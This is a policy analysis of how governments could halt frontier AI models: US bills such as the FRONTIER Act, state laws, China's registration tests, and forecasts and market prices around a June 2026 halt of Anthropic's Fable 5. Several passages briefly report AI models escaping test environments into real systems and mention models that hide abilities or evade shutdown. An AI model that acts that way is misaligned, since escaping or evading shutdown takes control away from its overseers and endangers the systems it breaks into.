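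The harm must also come about in one of several ways. The model could help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, if that help is not publicly available. It could carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. It could also evade the control of its developer or user. The list does not include swaying an election, so the bill would not help officials act on that kind of influence, which they already find hard to do.

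The bill would cover any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of its revenue. The five or so largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed auditor. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary, who could decide not to act.

An order would come in two stages. The secretary could first issue a *provisional order*, lasting at most 45 days, on a preliminary determination and without any technical assessment. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem before that order, unless the secretary decided in writing that the danger was too imminent. To continue the halt, the secretary would have to issue a *final order*, with written findings, before the provisional one expired. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number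 of times by making a new finding each time.

The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from that request to hold it and decide. The secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. That would be an improvement on June, when Anthropic got a deadline but no details. However, the secretary would pick the hearing officer.

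Under the July text, no court could suspend a provisional order before a final order replaced it, except over a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. Once the final order was issued, a company could sue only in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. A company under a mistaken provisional order would have to wait for up to six weeks, and willfully defying the order could bring ten years in prison. In this one respect the bill is harsher than existing law, under which Legion LegalTech was able to ask a judge for a preliminary order within days of the Fable 5 shutdown.

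The secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, which would go to four congressional committees within three days. A provisional order against a model used only inside a company could therefore take effect and lapse without the public knowing. Anyone writing resolution criteria for a question about the FRONTIER Act should say whether such an order counts if it is disclosed months later.

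Orders under section 8 could also be narrower than the one in June. The secretary could restrict particular users or uses, or suspend a model only until it had a specified safeguard. By default, an order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company couldn't avoid the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

Perhaps the most important clause for a forecaster makes section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any such restriction imposed by other means. Because the clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, a company might even use it to challenge an informal request.

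But section 8 applies only when catastrophe is a substantial part of the official's reason. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get hold of the models. An official who gave that reason again could argue that section 8 did not apply, and would face fewer limits because the alleged danger was smaller. Anthropic could reply that the real reason was the jailbreak, and a judge would have to determine the officials' actual reason.

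### The other bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, also appeared on 23 July. It would let the homeland security secretary decide whether to halt a model, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The triggers include at least 10 deaths, at least $100 million in economic damage, a model that tries to hide its abilities or evade shutdown, and other losses of control, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

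These thresholds are far below the FRONTIER Act's, and some require no damage. The Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's models left their test environment, would arguably have qualified as a loss of control. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same breach would probably have been a "critical safety incident", which a company must report, but an emergency order would have required a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

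The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a bill that would generally cover models built with more than $100 million of computing, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI. Responses would escalate from slowing a model down to limiting access, suspending it and shutting it off. Companies would have to build the technical means for each in advance. Ignoring an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

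Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme at the Energy Department and forbid anyone to release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless its developer took part. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. A developer that took part could still release a model with alarming test results, at least until Congress acted on the department's recommendations for a permanent system.

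None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, one of its Democratic sponsors, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models during tests (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

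Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals that would also let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government testers inside the companies and let officials limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of the draft's provisions would take 18 months to take effect, but the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost at once.

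All of these bills die when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors must start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. In September Trump pledged not to "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, and a bill that made section 8 the only route would also take power away from the president. A statute could be in force by the end of 2027, but that isn't a safe assumption.

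### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

None of the three state laws on frontier AI expressly gives an official the power to stop a model. Bullock describes them as laws about transparency and incident reporting, with outside audits in Illinois. California's law has so little detail that xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones safety plan. The fine for violating the California law is up to $1 million.

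The legislatures of California and New York both voted to go further. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature voted in 2025 to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought the bill much closer to California's law.

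A state may not need a special law to halt a model, though. Florida has tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues' September review. If a judge granted Florida's request, it would be the first known order halting a frontier developer's work on new models, and hardly anyone forecasting federal action is watching Florida. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden the three frontier laws but left states free to enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. None of the newer federal proposals would override stronger state laws.

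### China's registration system

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Officials interpret this to cover most general chatbots. The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which tests the service before the national office decides.

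A 2024 technical standard specifies the tests. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The refusal rate must be at least 95% for the first set and no more than 5% for the second. Without the limit on the second set, a model could pass easily by refusing everything.

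China puts answers that offend "core socialist values" first among the risks. So influence over opinion is a routine reason for keeping a model off the market there, while Western governments have found it nearly impossible to use as a ground for halting one.

The regulator publishes lists of services that have registered but not of those it has rejected, so outsiders can't distinguish a refusal from a slow application or a company's change of plans. Chinese officials may already have blocked a frontier model, perhaps several times, without anyone abroad being able to tell.

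A refusal before launch wouldn't be a forced halt, since nobody loses access to a model that was never available. After launch, officials can order a suspension if a company refuses to correct violations or the violations are serious, and users would notice. The measures don't cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, so they are poorly suited to stopping training. The Chinese state does, however, have many other ways to pressure a company.

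The MONITOR Act would create a similar problem for American statistics. A refused licence would not count as a halt, so even a country with the strictest controls could have a base rate of zero.

### Would the June jailbreak have met the FRONTIER Act's threshold?

If the July text had been law on 12 June, Fable 5 would almost certainly have been large enough to count as a frontier model. Amazon's researchers directed the model throughout, so it did not carry out an unsupervised attack or escape anyone's control. Officials would therefore have had to argue, from the one exploit it wrote, that Fable 5 could help somebody build a cyber weapon.

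They would then have needed to show that this help was not publicly available. Anthropic's finding that weaker public models could reproduce the exploit might not be enough to defeat that claim. A separate clause excludes information that people can find elsewhere only if they can get it "from a source other than a foundation model", so a government lawyer could argue that rival chatbots don't count. Anthropic would do better to rely on the fact that the researchers had used code with known flaws, which anyone could look up.

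The damage is harder to assess, because it depends on what Fable 5 could have done if someone had removed the rest of its safeguards. A self-spreading attack on hospitals or banks could plausibly cause a billion dollars in damage, but that doesn't establish that Fable 5 made one materially more likely that week. On the public evidence, Amazon's finding did not meet the threshold, though the NSA may have known more.

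Lutnick could probably have stopped Fable 5 anyway. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, and he could have cited the NSA's warning about the guardrails. He could have skipped the notice period by writing that the danger was too close to wait. No court could have reviewed his judgement of the evidence before a final order.

If Anthropic had asked for a hearing the same day, Lutnick would have had until 12 July to decide, and a provisional order could have lasted until 19 July. If Anthropic had waited until the last permitted day to ask, the order could have lasted until 27 July. The actual controls ended on 30 June. A final order would have been much harder to justify, because Lutnick would have had to put the evidence in writing and let Anthropic respond with its tests of other models.

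An order must describe the circumstances that make each model dangerous, and the jailbreak concerned only Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick might therefore have had to leave Mythos 5 out of the order, or find that Anthropic's choice of partners posed a catastrophic risk.

### Would a statute make halts rarer or easier?

A statute might make halts rarer, because the government would have to meet the threshold, give written reasons and let a company fix the problem first. Bullock objected that the June order rested on improvised powers and gave Anthropic no due process. The exclusivity clause would also make it riskier for the government to improvise again.

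The opposite view is that officials use the powers they have. A secretary with section 8 powers wouldn't need a strained theory about exports that a judge might reject. An auditor's referral would give the secretary a written warning, and ignoring it would look terrible if something then went wrong. The worked example supports this view, since a weak case would probably have been enough for the first 45 days.

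Which effect is larger depends on whether a lack of legal power now holds officials back. For a model on public sale, it mostly doesn't. The illustrative chance used earlier that officials with a trigger and a motive would find a usable power was 80%. Even a perfect statute could raise that only to 100%, which would multiply the chance of a halt by 1.25. If having to explain themselves to Congress within three days made officials even modestly less willing to act, that would cancel out the gain.

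Training and in-house use are different, because American officials have no well-established power to stop either. If officials have a 20% chance of finding a usable power, a statute that guaranteed one would make a halt five times as likely. The 20% is only a guess, but it seems fairly safe to say that a statute would make a halt more likely. So if Congress passes something like section 8, forecasters should raise their estimates for development halts considerably and leave those for another public withdrawal roughly unchanged. They should also expect any halt to be easier to extend, because the secretary could use the first written finding as a template for the next.

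## Forecasts made before and during the June 2026 halt

No public forecasting question opened before 12 June 2026 seems to have been about whether a government would order a company to take a named AI model off the market. Forecasters had made numerical forecasts of several related events. Lawyers had described the power that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would use against Anthropic, but hadn't estimated how likely it was to be used. Numerical forecasts became plentiful only after the order, when traders began betting on when Fable 5 would return.

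### Questions and scenarios from before the order

Some early questions came out of the campaign to pause the training of large models. Eighty people traded on Manifold over whether the United States would commit to legal restrictions on large training runs before 2025, and the question resolved no. Forecasters on Metaculus later gave a 0.1% chance that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a voluntary safety pause of all training runs above a certain size before 2026.

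The closest match was the Metaculus question about a formal US veto over frontier AI before 2028, which forecasters gave a 10% chance. It opened a year and a day before the order, and only 18 people had forecast on it. It stays open until the end of 2027, so it has no score yet.

Shortly before Anthropic released Fable 5, a contract on the exchange Kalshi that a model called Mythos would reach the public before 2027 was priced at 90 cents, according to Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*. The contract would pay $1 if that happened, so the price implied a probability of roughly 90%. Traders could not bet on whether officials would let the model stay available.

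The scenario *AI 2027* got the danger partly right. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, builds a model that is good at hacking and could help terrorists design biological weapons. The company reassures the government that the model will refuse malicious requests, and in June 2026 Anthropic and the White House were arguing over a similar reassurance. The scenario's politics were less like those of June. In its slower ending, the government combines the leading projects and brings in outside overseers. OpenBrain shuts down its most capable model itself after learning that the model is misaligned, according to AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*

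Other writers expected the government to take over AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examined a single project under direct federal control, perhaps using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* estimated the chance of a government-led project from base rates. These rates depended heavily on the reference class, as the government had led 23% of past AI developments but 78% of megaprojects.

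Both works named competition with China, or national security more broadly, as the likely motive. Officials with that motive want the most capable model for themselves. These scenarios gave little help in forecasting the halt, because the officials who met on 12 June wanted one company to withdraw one product.

### The letter in the legal surveys

Soon after GPT-4 came out, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the Commerce Department could inform a company that it needed a licence to export an AI model, even if the model was otherwise uncontrolled. Lutnick relied on this power in his letter. CSET's example was a foreign company passing an American model to someone who might use it to develop a missile. CSET also noted that export controls could not restrict activity wholly inside the United States involving no foreigners. That limit still formally applied in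 June 2026, but Americans lost access to Fable 5 as well.

In July 2024 LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranked eleven groups of federal powers by likely usefulness. The Defense Production Act came first and export controls second, with new uses for AI oversight "likely in the near future". LawAI discussed "is informed" letters by name and cited one from August 2022 that barred NVIDIA from sending certain chips to China and Russia without a licence. It then asked whether Commerce could tell a developer that its model would help make biological weapons and forbid its release.

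LawAI's scenario is close to what happened, except that the actual halt concerned cyberattacks instead of biological weapons, and a model already on sale instead of a new release. LawAI raised the scenario as a free-speech problem and wasn't predicting it. It also used phrases such as "reasonably likely" instead of percentages to avoid giving a false impression of confidence, so nobody can score the survey's accuracy.

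LawAI's list included some less obvious routes, such as action by the Federal Trade Commission. The commission had already reached settlements that made companies delete models built with illegally collected data, although LawAI doubted that it would start licensing frontier AI. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (2025), by a Marine Corps lawyer, covered reviews of foreign investment, export controls and sanctions law. The Center for American Progress looked at federal purchasing, the Defense Production Act and emergency powers. A forecaster who had read all of these would have known of many possible instruments but had no strong reason to single out the letter.

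Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published in December 2025, best anticipated the legal argument. It argued that a company running a model could count as the exporter of any controlled information the model gave to foreigners. A user's jailbreak would not automatically clear the company, because civil liability for export violations doesn't depend on fault. Researchers at the Law Reform Institute had tested models from four American developers and found that each produced, without any jailbreak, information that the arms-export rules would probably control.

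Just Security recommended guidance and rules focused on the most sensitive fields, and considered blanket restrictions unworkable. By the end of 2025, published work had discussed the legal instrument, the theory about outputs and the problem of jailbreaks. The main concern was weapons designs, and none of these works seems to have predicted that officials would use a letter to cut off everyone's access to a chatbot.

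### What the public could see by 11 June

A fair test of the forecasts must exclude what became known later, including Amazon's jailbreak and the NSA's reported push for emergency controls. Several public signs still pointed towards an order. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported in May that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120. That month the government also announced a task force to test models before release, which *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called a sharp reversal of its hands-off policy. A national security memorandum on AI followed on 5 June, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

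Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block or reverse a model's deployment if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, as Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) noted. He also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon at the time.

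The evidence against an order was about as strong as the evidence for one. The executive order of 2 June made testing voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Rozenshtein observed that export controls had not traditionally covered remote use of American software. Trump had also rescinded the Biden rule on model weights. The House's January vote to extend export controls to remote access supported both predictions, since it suggested that Congress wanted the power used and that Commerce didn't yet have it.

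Most of the signs that the government would order a halt were equally consistent with a request. Officials who wanted a say over releases could ask Anthropic for it, and the company had been restricting Mythos without being forced to. On 11 June, it was probably sensible to forecast more government involvement, with a small chance of compulsion.

The US government had ordered no frontier model offline in the 42 full months between ChatGPT's release and June 2026, so Laplace's rule gives a rough probability of (0 + 1) / (42 + 2), or about 2%, for an order in the next month. If the signs were three times as common before an order as in an ordinary month, which is only a guess, the odds rise from 1 to 43 to 3 to 43, or about 7%. A forecaster who published 7% would have received a Brier score of 0.86, where 1 is the worst possible, without making any obvious mistake.

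### Bets on the return date

Kalshi soon listed contracts on whether Anthropic would restore general access to Fable 5 for US customers before various dates. Polymarket, a similar site where people trade with cryptocurrency, listed its own.

Traders were very optimistic at first. Octagon AI (2026), which publishes automated analysis of prediction markets, reported that the Kalshi price on 14 June implied a 79% chance that the halted model would return before 20 June, although press reports suggested a return would take a few weeks. Octagon's own forecasting model gave a 68.5% chance for the same date, but its summary called a return by then "extremely improbable".

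Talks in Washington ended on 16 June with the controls still in place. Around 17 June, Kalshi reported a 57% chance that access would return before 1 July, 67% before 10 July and 75% before 17 July. That leaves a 10% chance of a return on 1–9 July, 8% on 10–16 July and 25% later. The controls ended on 30 June and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, in the period to which traders had given a 10% chance.

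For comparison with the scores below, always saying 50% would earn 0.25.

| Site and date of price | Event | Price | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, 14 June | US access before 20 June | 79% | No | 0.62 |
| Kalshi, 14 June | US access before 1 July | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| Polymarket, 15 June | US access by 22 June | 59.5% | No | 0.35 |
| Polymarket, 15 June | US access by 1 July | 78.5% | Yes | 0.05 |
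| Polymarket, 16 June | Ban rescinded by 30 June | 49% | Yes | 0.26 |
| Kalshi, about 17 June | US access before 1 July | 57% | No | 0.32 |
| Kalshi, about 17 June | US access before 10 July | 67% | Yes | 0.11 |
| Kalshi, about 17 June | US access before 17 July | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| Kalshi, 23 June | US access before 1 July | 36% | No | 0.13 |
| Kalshi, 23 June | US access before 10 July | 55% | Yes | 0.20 |
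| Kalshi, 23 June | US access before 17 July | 74% | Yes | 0.07 |
| Polymarket, 24 June | US access by 30 June | 41% | No | 0.17 |
| Polymarket, 24 June | US access by 1 July | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

Octagon AI lists Kalshi's contracts for 15 and 20 June as settled "no", and Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 17?* (2026) records the same result for a Polymarket contract. The other outcomes in the table follow from the contracts' rules and the dates when access was restored.

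The three Kalshi prices from about 17 June have an average score of 0.17, somewhat better than a coin toss. If Anthropic had switched Fable 5 back on during the evening of 30 June, the average would have been 0.12.

### How the wording changed the outcome

On 14 June, Kalshi's traders gave an 80% chance that access to Fable 5 would return before 1 July. A day later, Polymarket's traders gave a 78.5% chance that it would return by 1 July. The two groups held almost the same view of when the model would return, but Kalshi's price scored 0.64 and Polymarket's scored 0.05. Nearly all of that difference comes from whether the contract counted a return on 1 July itself.

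The contract on rescinding the ban depended on a legal change, not on restored access, and an official announcement by the end of 30 June was enough. CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026) gave the contract's price as 49% on 16 June. The contract should have paid out even though nobody could use Fable 5 until 1 July.

CryptoSlate thought the market's wording favoured traders betting that the ban would not be rescinded, because officials might lift only part of it. But under the rules reproduced in Polymarket Explorer's *US government rescinds Claude Fable 5 foreigner ban by…?* (2026), a partial lifting would count if it restored public access for some foreigners. Traders who relied on CryptoSlate's commentary could therefore have correctly predicted a partial lifting and still bet on the wrong side.

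Polymarket's contracts on US access would also have paid out while the ban remained in force if Anthropic had built nationality checks and readmitted only Americans. The Mythos 5 contract in Orrery's *Will Claude Mythos 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* (2026) required only one American partner to regain access, which Lutnick's letter of 26 June made possible. Restoring access privately in this way would not have satisfied the Fable 5 contracts.

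During the halt, FutureSearch wrote a more ambitious question. It forecast a 40% chance that Americans would regain Fable 5 without Anthropic fully meeting the White House's demands, which included nearly jailbreak-proof safeguards. Anthropic never produced such safeguards, which points to yes. But the question would also resolve to no if access stayed off until a broader deal, and access did return through a negotiated settlement. The forecast scores 0.36 if the answer is yes and 0.16 if it is no. FutureSearch had apparently not allowed for officials settling for less than they had asked for.

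The problem continued after the halt. In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved organisations. Stokastic's *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (2026) explained that this satisfied a contract on the next Mythos-class model but left open the contract on a public release under the Mythos name.

### What the prices say about forecasting skill

Some of these prices were based on very little trading. The rescission contract had attracted $334 from 14 traders by 14 June, and $12,650 from 93 traders two days later. Polymarket's main set of return dates had more trading, about $147,000 by 15 June according to CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026).

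On 24 June, Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* gave a 41% chance that access would return by that date and a 65% chance by 1 July. Taken literally, the prices implied a 24% chance that access would return on 1 July itself, which it did. But only $40 had been traded on the 30 June contract, compared with $134,000 on the 1 July contract, so the gap was much more likely due to traders neglecting the 30 June contract than to foresight.

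Prices in better-funded markets also swung widely. The 1 July contract had risen 37 points just before it reached 65%, and another late-June listing, on Polymarket Explorer's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 31?*, showed it at 17%. Explanations for such swings may be unreliable. For example, Octagon AI's automated commentary attributed one fall partly to Anthropic's pricing and wrongly stated that access had already returned on 18 June.

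The end of the halt also surprised traders. About a day before access was confirmed, they priced a return by 3 July at around 24%, judging by the rise recorded in Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?* (2026). The contract seems to have been new, so this may have been little more than an opening quote. Still, a few officials were deciding the matter in private, so outsiders could not have known much about their timing.

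The table's thirteen rows amount to far fewer than thirteen independent tests of skill. Twelve depend on the date when one company restored one model, and the other depends on a government decision announced the day before. A trader who guessed the restoration date correctly would therefore look skilled across the whole table.

The scores prove little, because the ranking of Octagon AI's model against Kalshi's prices depends on the day chosen. The model did better over the three contracts it covered on 14 June, averaging 0.32 against 0.43 for the prices, but worse over five contracts on 23 June, averaging 0.17 against 0.09. On both days the model was more doubtful than traders about an early return. That helped on 14 June, when traders were too optimistic, and hurt on 23 June, after their optimism had faded.

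On 4 July, Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?* (2026) showed a Polymarket price of 44% for a second order, on $5,500 of trading. During the halt, FutureSearch had given a 12% chance of a comparable order against another developer by the end of the year. If 2026 ends without a second order, these two forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.19 and 0.01 (lower is better), but a forecast of 0% would have scored better than either.

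## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Forecasters of a second American order have only one worldwide withdrawal to learn from. The other halts, and the incidents after which officials did not impose a halt, provide a little more evidence.

In the table, days to the order run from the trigger. A dash means that the column does not apply.

| Case | Instrument | Law made for this? | Trigger | Harm and domain | Days to order | Days in force | Terms of return | Later ruling |
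|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, US, 2019 | Emergency aviation order | Yes | Second crash | Done, air safety | 3 | 616 | New software, pilot training | None known |
| Biblis reactors, Germany, 2011 | Atomic Energy Act order | Yes | Fukushima | Done in Japan, feared in Germany, radiation | 7 | Reactors never reopened | None | Unlawful |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | GDPR order | No | Data leak | Done but small, personal data | 10 | 29 | Notices, right to object, age gate | Court annulled a later fine |
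| Meta's AI training, Brazil, 2024 | Data protection order | No | New privacy policy | Feared, personal data | 6 | 59 | Compliance plan | None known |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | GDPR order | No | DeepSeek's reply to the regulator | Feared, personal data | 1 | Still in place in March 2026 | None agreed | None known |
| Grok posts, Turkey, 2025 | Court order under internet law | No | Insults to the president | Done, content | No exact date | Not known | None | None known |
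| Grok, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, 2026 | Content and communications rules | No | Sexual images of real people | Done, content | No exact date | 22, 12 and under 7 | Limits on image editing, assurances | None known |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 | "Is informed" letter | No | Amazon's jailbreak | Feared, cyberattack | 1 | 18 | New classifier, closer work with officials | Customer dropped its lawsuit |
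| Encryption, US, 1990s | Export licensing | Yes | No single event | Feared, lost intelligence | – | Years, until 2000 | Technical review | Neither appeal ended the controls |
| Virus research, US, 2014 | Funding pause | No | Laboratory accidents | Feared, biological | 98 | 1,159 | Case-by-case review | None known |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Recommendation, by the regulator's account | No | Data concerns | Done, personal data | No exact date | 72 | Korean privacy policy, opt-out | None known |
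| SK Telecom's access to Mythos, 2026 | White House request | – | Suspected links to China | Feared, cyberattack | – | Not known | Not known | – |
| GPT-5.6, US, 2026 | White House request | – | Planned release | Feared, cyberattack | – | 13 | More government tests | – |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | No order known | – | OpenAI's models broke in | Done but limited, cyberattack | – | – | – | – |
| Test breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google, 2026 | No order known | – | Models entered real systems | Done but limited, cyberattack | – | – | – | – |
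| OpenAI's training pauses, 2026 | Company's decision | – | Incidents with its own models | Limited, cyberattack | – | About 14 in August | Company's choice | – |
| First Mythos model and Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | Companies' decisions | – | Companies' own safety concerns | Feared | – | – | Company's choice | – |
| Grok's praise of Hitler, US, 2025 | No order known | – | Posts on X | Done, content | – | – | – | – |

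The counts below cover the ten binding orders in the first eight rows; there are more orders than rows because three countries blocked Grok separately. The counts exclude the encryption controls, which were a standing rule for everyone and did not stop a product on a particular day.

### How often each pattern holds

Officials used a law already in force for all ten orders. None of the eight orders about AI used a law written for AI, partly because before August 2026 hardly any government outside China had an AI law that let it stop a model. An order made under a law written for the technology can also be unsound. Judges found, for example, that Hesse had misused Germany's Atomic Energy Act, which was about reactors.

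Nine of the ten orders stopped one company's product. The exception is Germany, where states closed several utilities' reactors in the same week, although only RWE challenged the closure in court, according to Power Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules*. Officials who single out a company don't have to set a general threshold. Anthropic protested on 12 June that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A developer seems less likely to be halted for a fault its rivals share, like the test breaches at four developers, so a forecaster should consider both how dangerous a model is and how far it stands out from its competitors.

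The idea that a trusted insider or a foreign regulator raises the alarm fits far fewer cases, at most four of the ten. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, is the only insider. Foreign regulators acted first on the 737 MAX, and Indonesia blocked Grok before Malaysia and the Philippines did, though all three governments could see the same images. An insider probably matters only when outsiders can't see the danger. Anyone could read Grok's posts or notice a missing privacy policy, but finding the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards took skilled testers.

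Officials in a hurry also tend to skip formal review. Merkel's government closed the reactors without "reference to independent regulatory advice", according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*. S&P Global reported that the June letter went out without an interagency review. The president of Italy's data protection authority issued the ChatGPT order alone. The FAA, by contrast, waited for better data. Little is public about how officials reached the other six decisions.

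Six of the ten orders ended within 59 days, after the company made concessions. Two others are evidence against expecting a quick return, because Boeing waited 616 days despite conceding a great deal, and nobody offered RWE any terms. The remaining two don't show whether concessions lead to a quick return, because DeepSeek made no concessions to Italy and Turkey blocked individual posts.

How long a halt lasts seems to depend on the work that has to be finished before it can end. Anthropic trained its new classifier in about two weeks. Airlines had to correct each aircraft, train pilots and carry out maintenance, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2022). The pause on virus research had the "explicit goal of developing a new policy framework", according to HHS, the US health department, and that took more than three years. Also, none of the six quick returns followed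 a death. If a model contributed to people dying, the 737 MAX would probably be a better guide to the length of the halt than Fable 5.

The terms for AI companies have mostly concerned their conduct. None of the conditions Sobhan reports from Lutnick's letter lifting the controls required Fable 5 to reach a particular level of safety. This made the conditions easier to accept but leaves more room for a second dispute.

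Officials also tend to keep the option to reimpose restrictions, as Italy's regulator did with ChatGPT, Indonesia with Grok and Lutnick with Anthropic's models. The next target could therefore be the previous one.

Six of the ten orders have an exact trigger date, and in all six officials acted within ten days. If two weeks pass after an alarming finding without an order, the odds of one should fall a good deal. But people choose trigger dates with hindsight. For example, the American grounding of the 737 MAX took 135 days if counted from the first crash in October 2018, when nobody knew there would be a second.

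As far as publicly known, no court shortened any of these halts. Judges ruled against one, the halt at Biblis, but only after the reactors had closed permanently. Analysts then expected RWE to claim around €187 million, according to Power Magazine, so a finance ministry may worry more about a lawsuit than the minister who wants the halt does.

### Cyber, biological and influence risks as triggers

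Four of the eight AI orders concerned content, three personal data and one hacking. None concerned biological weapons, although developers and governments have worried about them for years. A major reason is that someone can show an official the other dangers more quickly.

A tester can quickly show that a model is able to hack by giving it some software and checking whether the flaw it reports is real. Judging how much the result matters is harder, because jailbreaks had no agreed severity scale like the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which Anthropic cites as the one for ordinary software flaws. Officials could therefore see within a day that Amazon's technique worked and still disagree with Anthropic about whether it was dangerous.

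The people who worry about hacking are also well placed to complain to the government. Banks can go to the Treasury, intelligence agencies can go to the White House, and a large technology company can reach a cabinet secretary. Sobhan reported that CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons on the day the controls ended. Network defenders, however, push for access because they want to use the same models for repairs, which helps keep a halt short. Export law can be read to cover hacking because of fears about foreign military intelligence, but that reading is doubtful.

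A biological danger is slow to demonstrate because testers will not make a pathogen to prove that a chatbot can help with it, so they rely on indirect tests. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had small groups draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. By its account, those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. A written plan is weak evidence that its author could do the laboratory work, and Anthropic concluded only that it could not rule out a serious danger. It added stronger safeguards and released the model. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

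OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that Britain's AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in such safeguards, and that some of the reports led to repairs. No government is known to have asked for a model to be withdrawn. So a jailbreak doesn't lead to a government order by itself, even when the safeguard is meant to prevent a pandemic. The testers' cooperation with the company surely helped to avoid an order, and the models of 2025 were also much weaker than Fable 5.

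American testing in 2026 focused even more on hacking, and hacking ability determines which models the government's voluntary framework covers. An official who learned of a biological danger would have less of a procedure to follow than one who learned of a hacking danger.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence leads regulators to systematically neglect certain risks. It compares current debates with those over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which calls for better evidence helped industries delay regulation. The argument fits biological risk well, because conclusive proof might be an outbreak, but it fits the June order badly, because officials acted on about a day's evidence and critics thought they should have waited for more.

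Biosecurity researchers would be the first to press for a halt over biological risks, and in 2014 they and their allies needed months to get a funding pause. If investigators traced an outbreak to a model, almost everybody would join them. American rules on possessing dangerous pathogens don't cover a chatbot's advice, but export rules already restrict help with biological weapons, so an "is informed" letter about biology might hold up better in court than the June letter would have.

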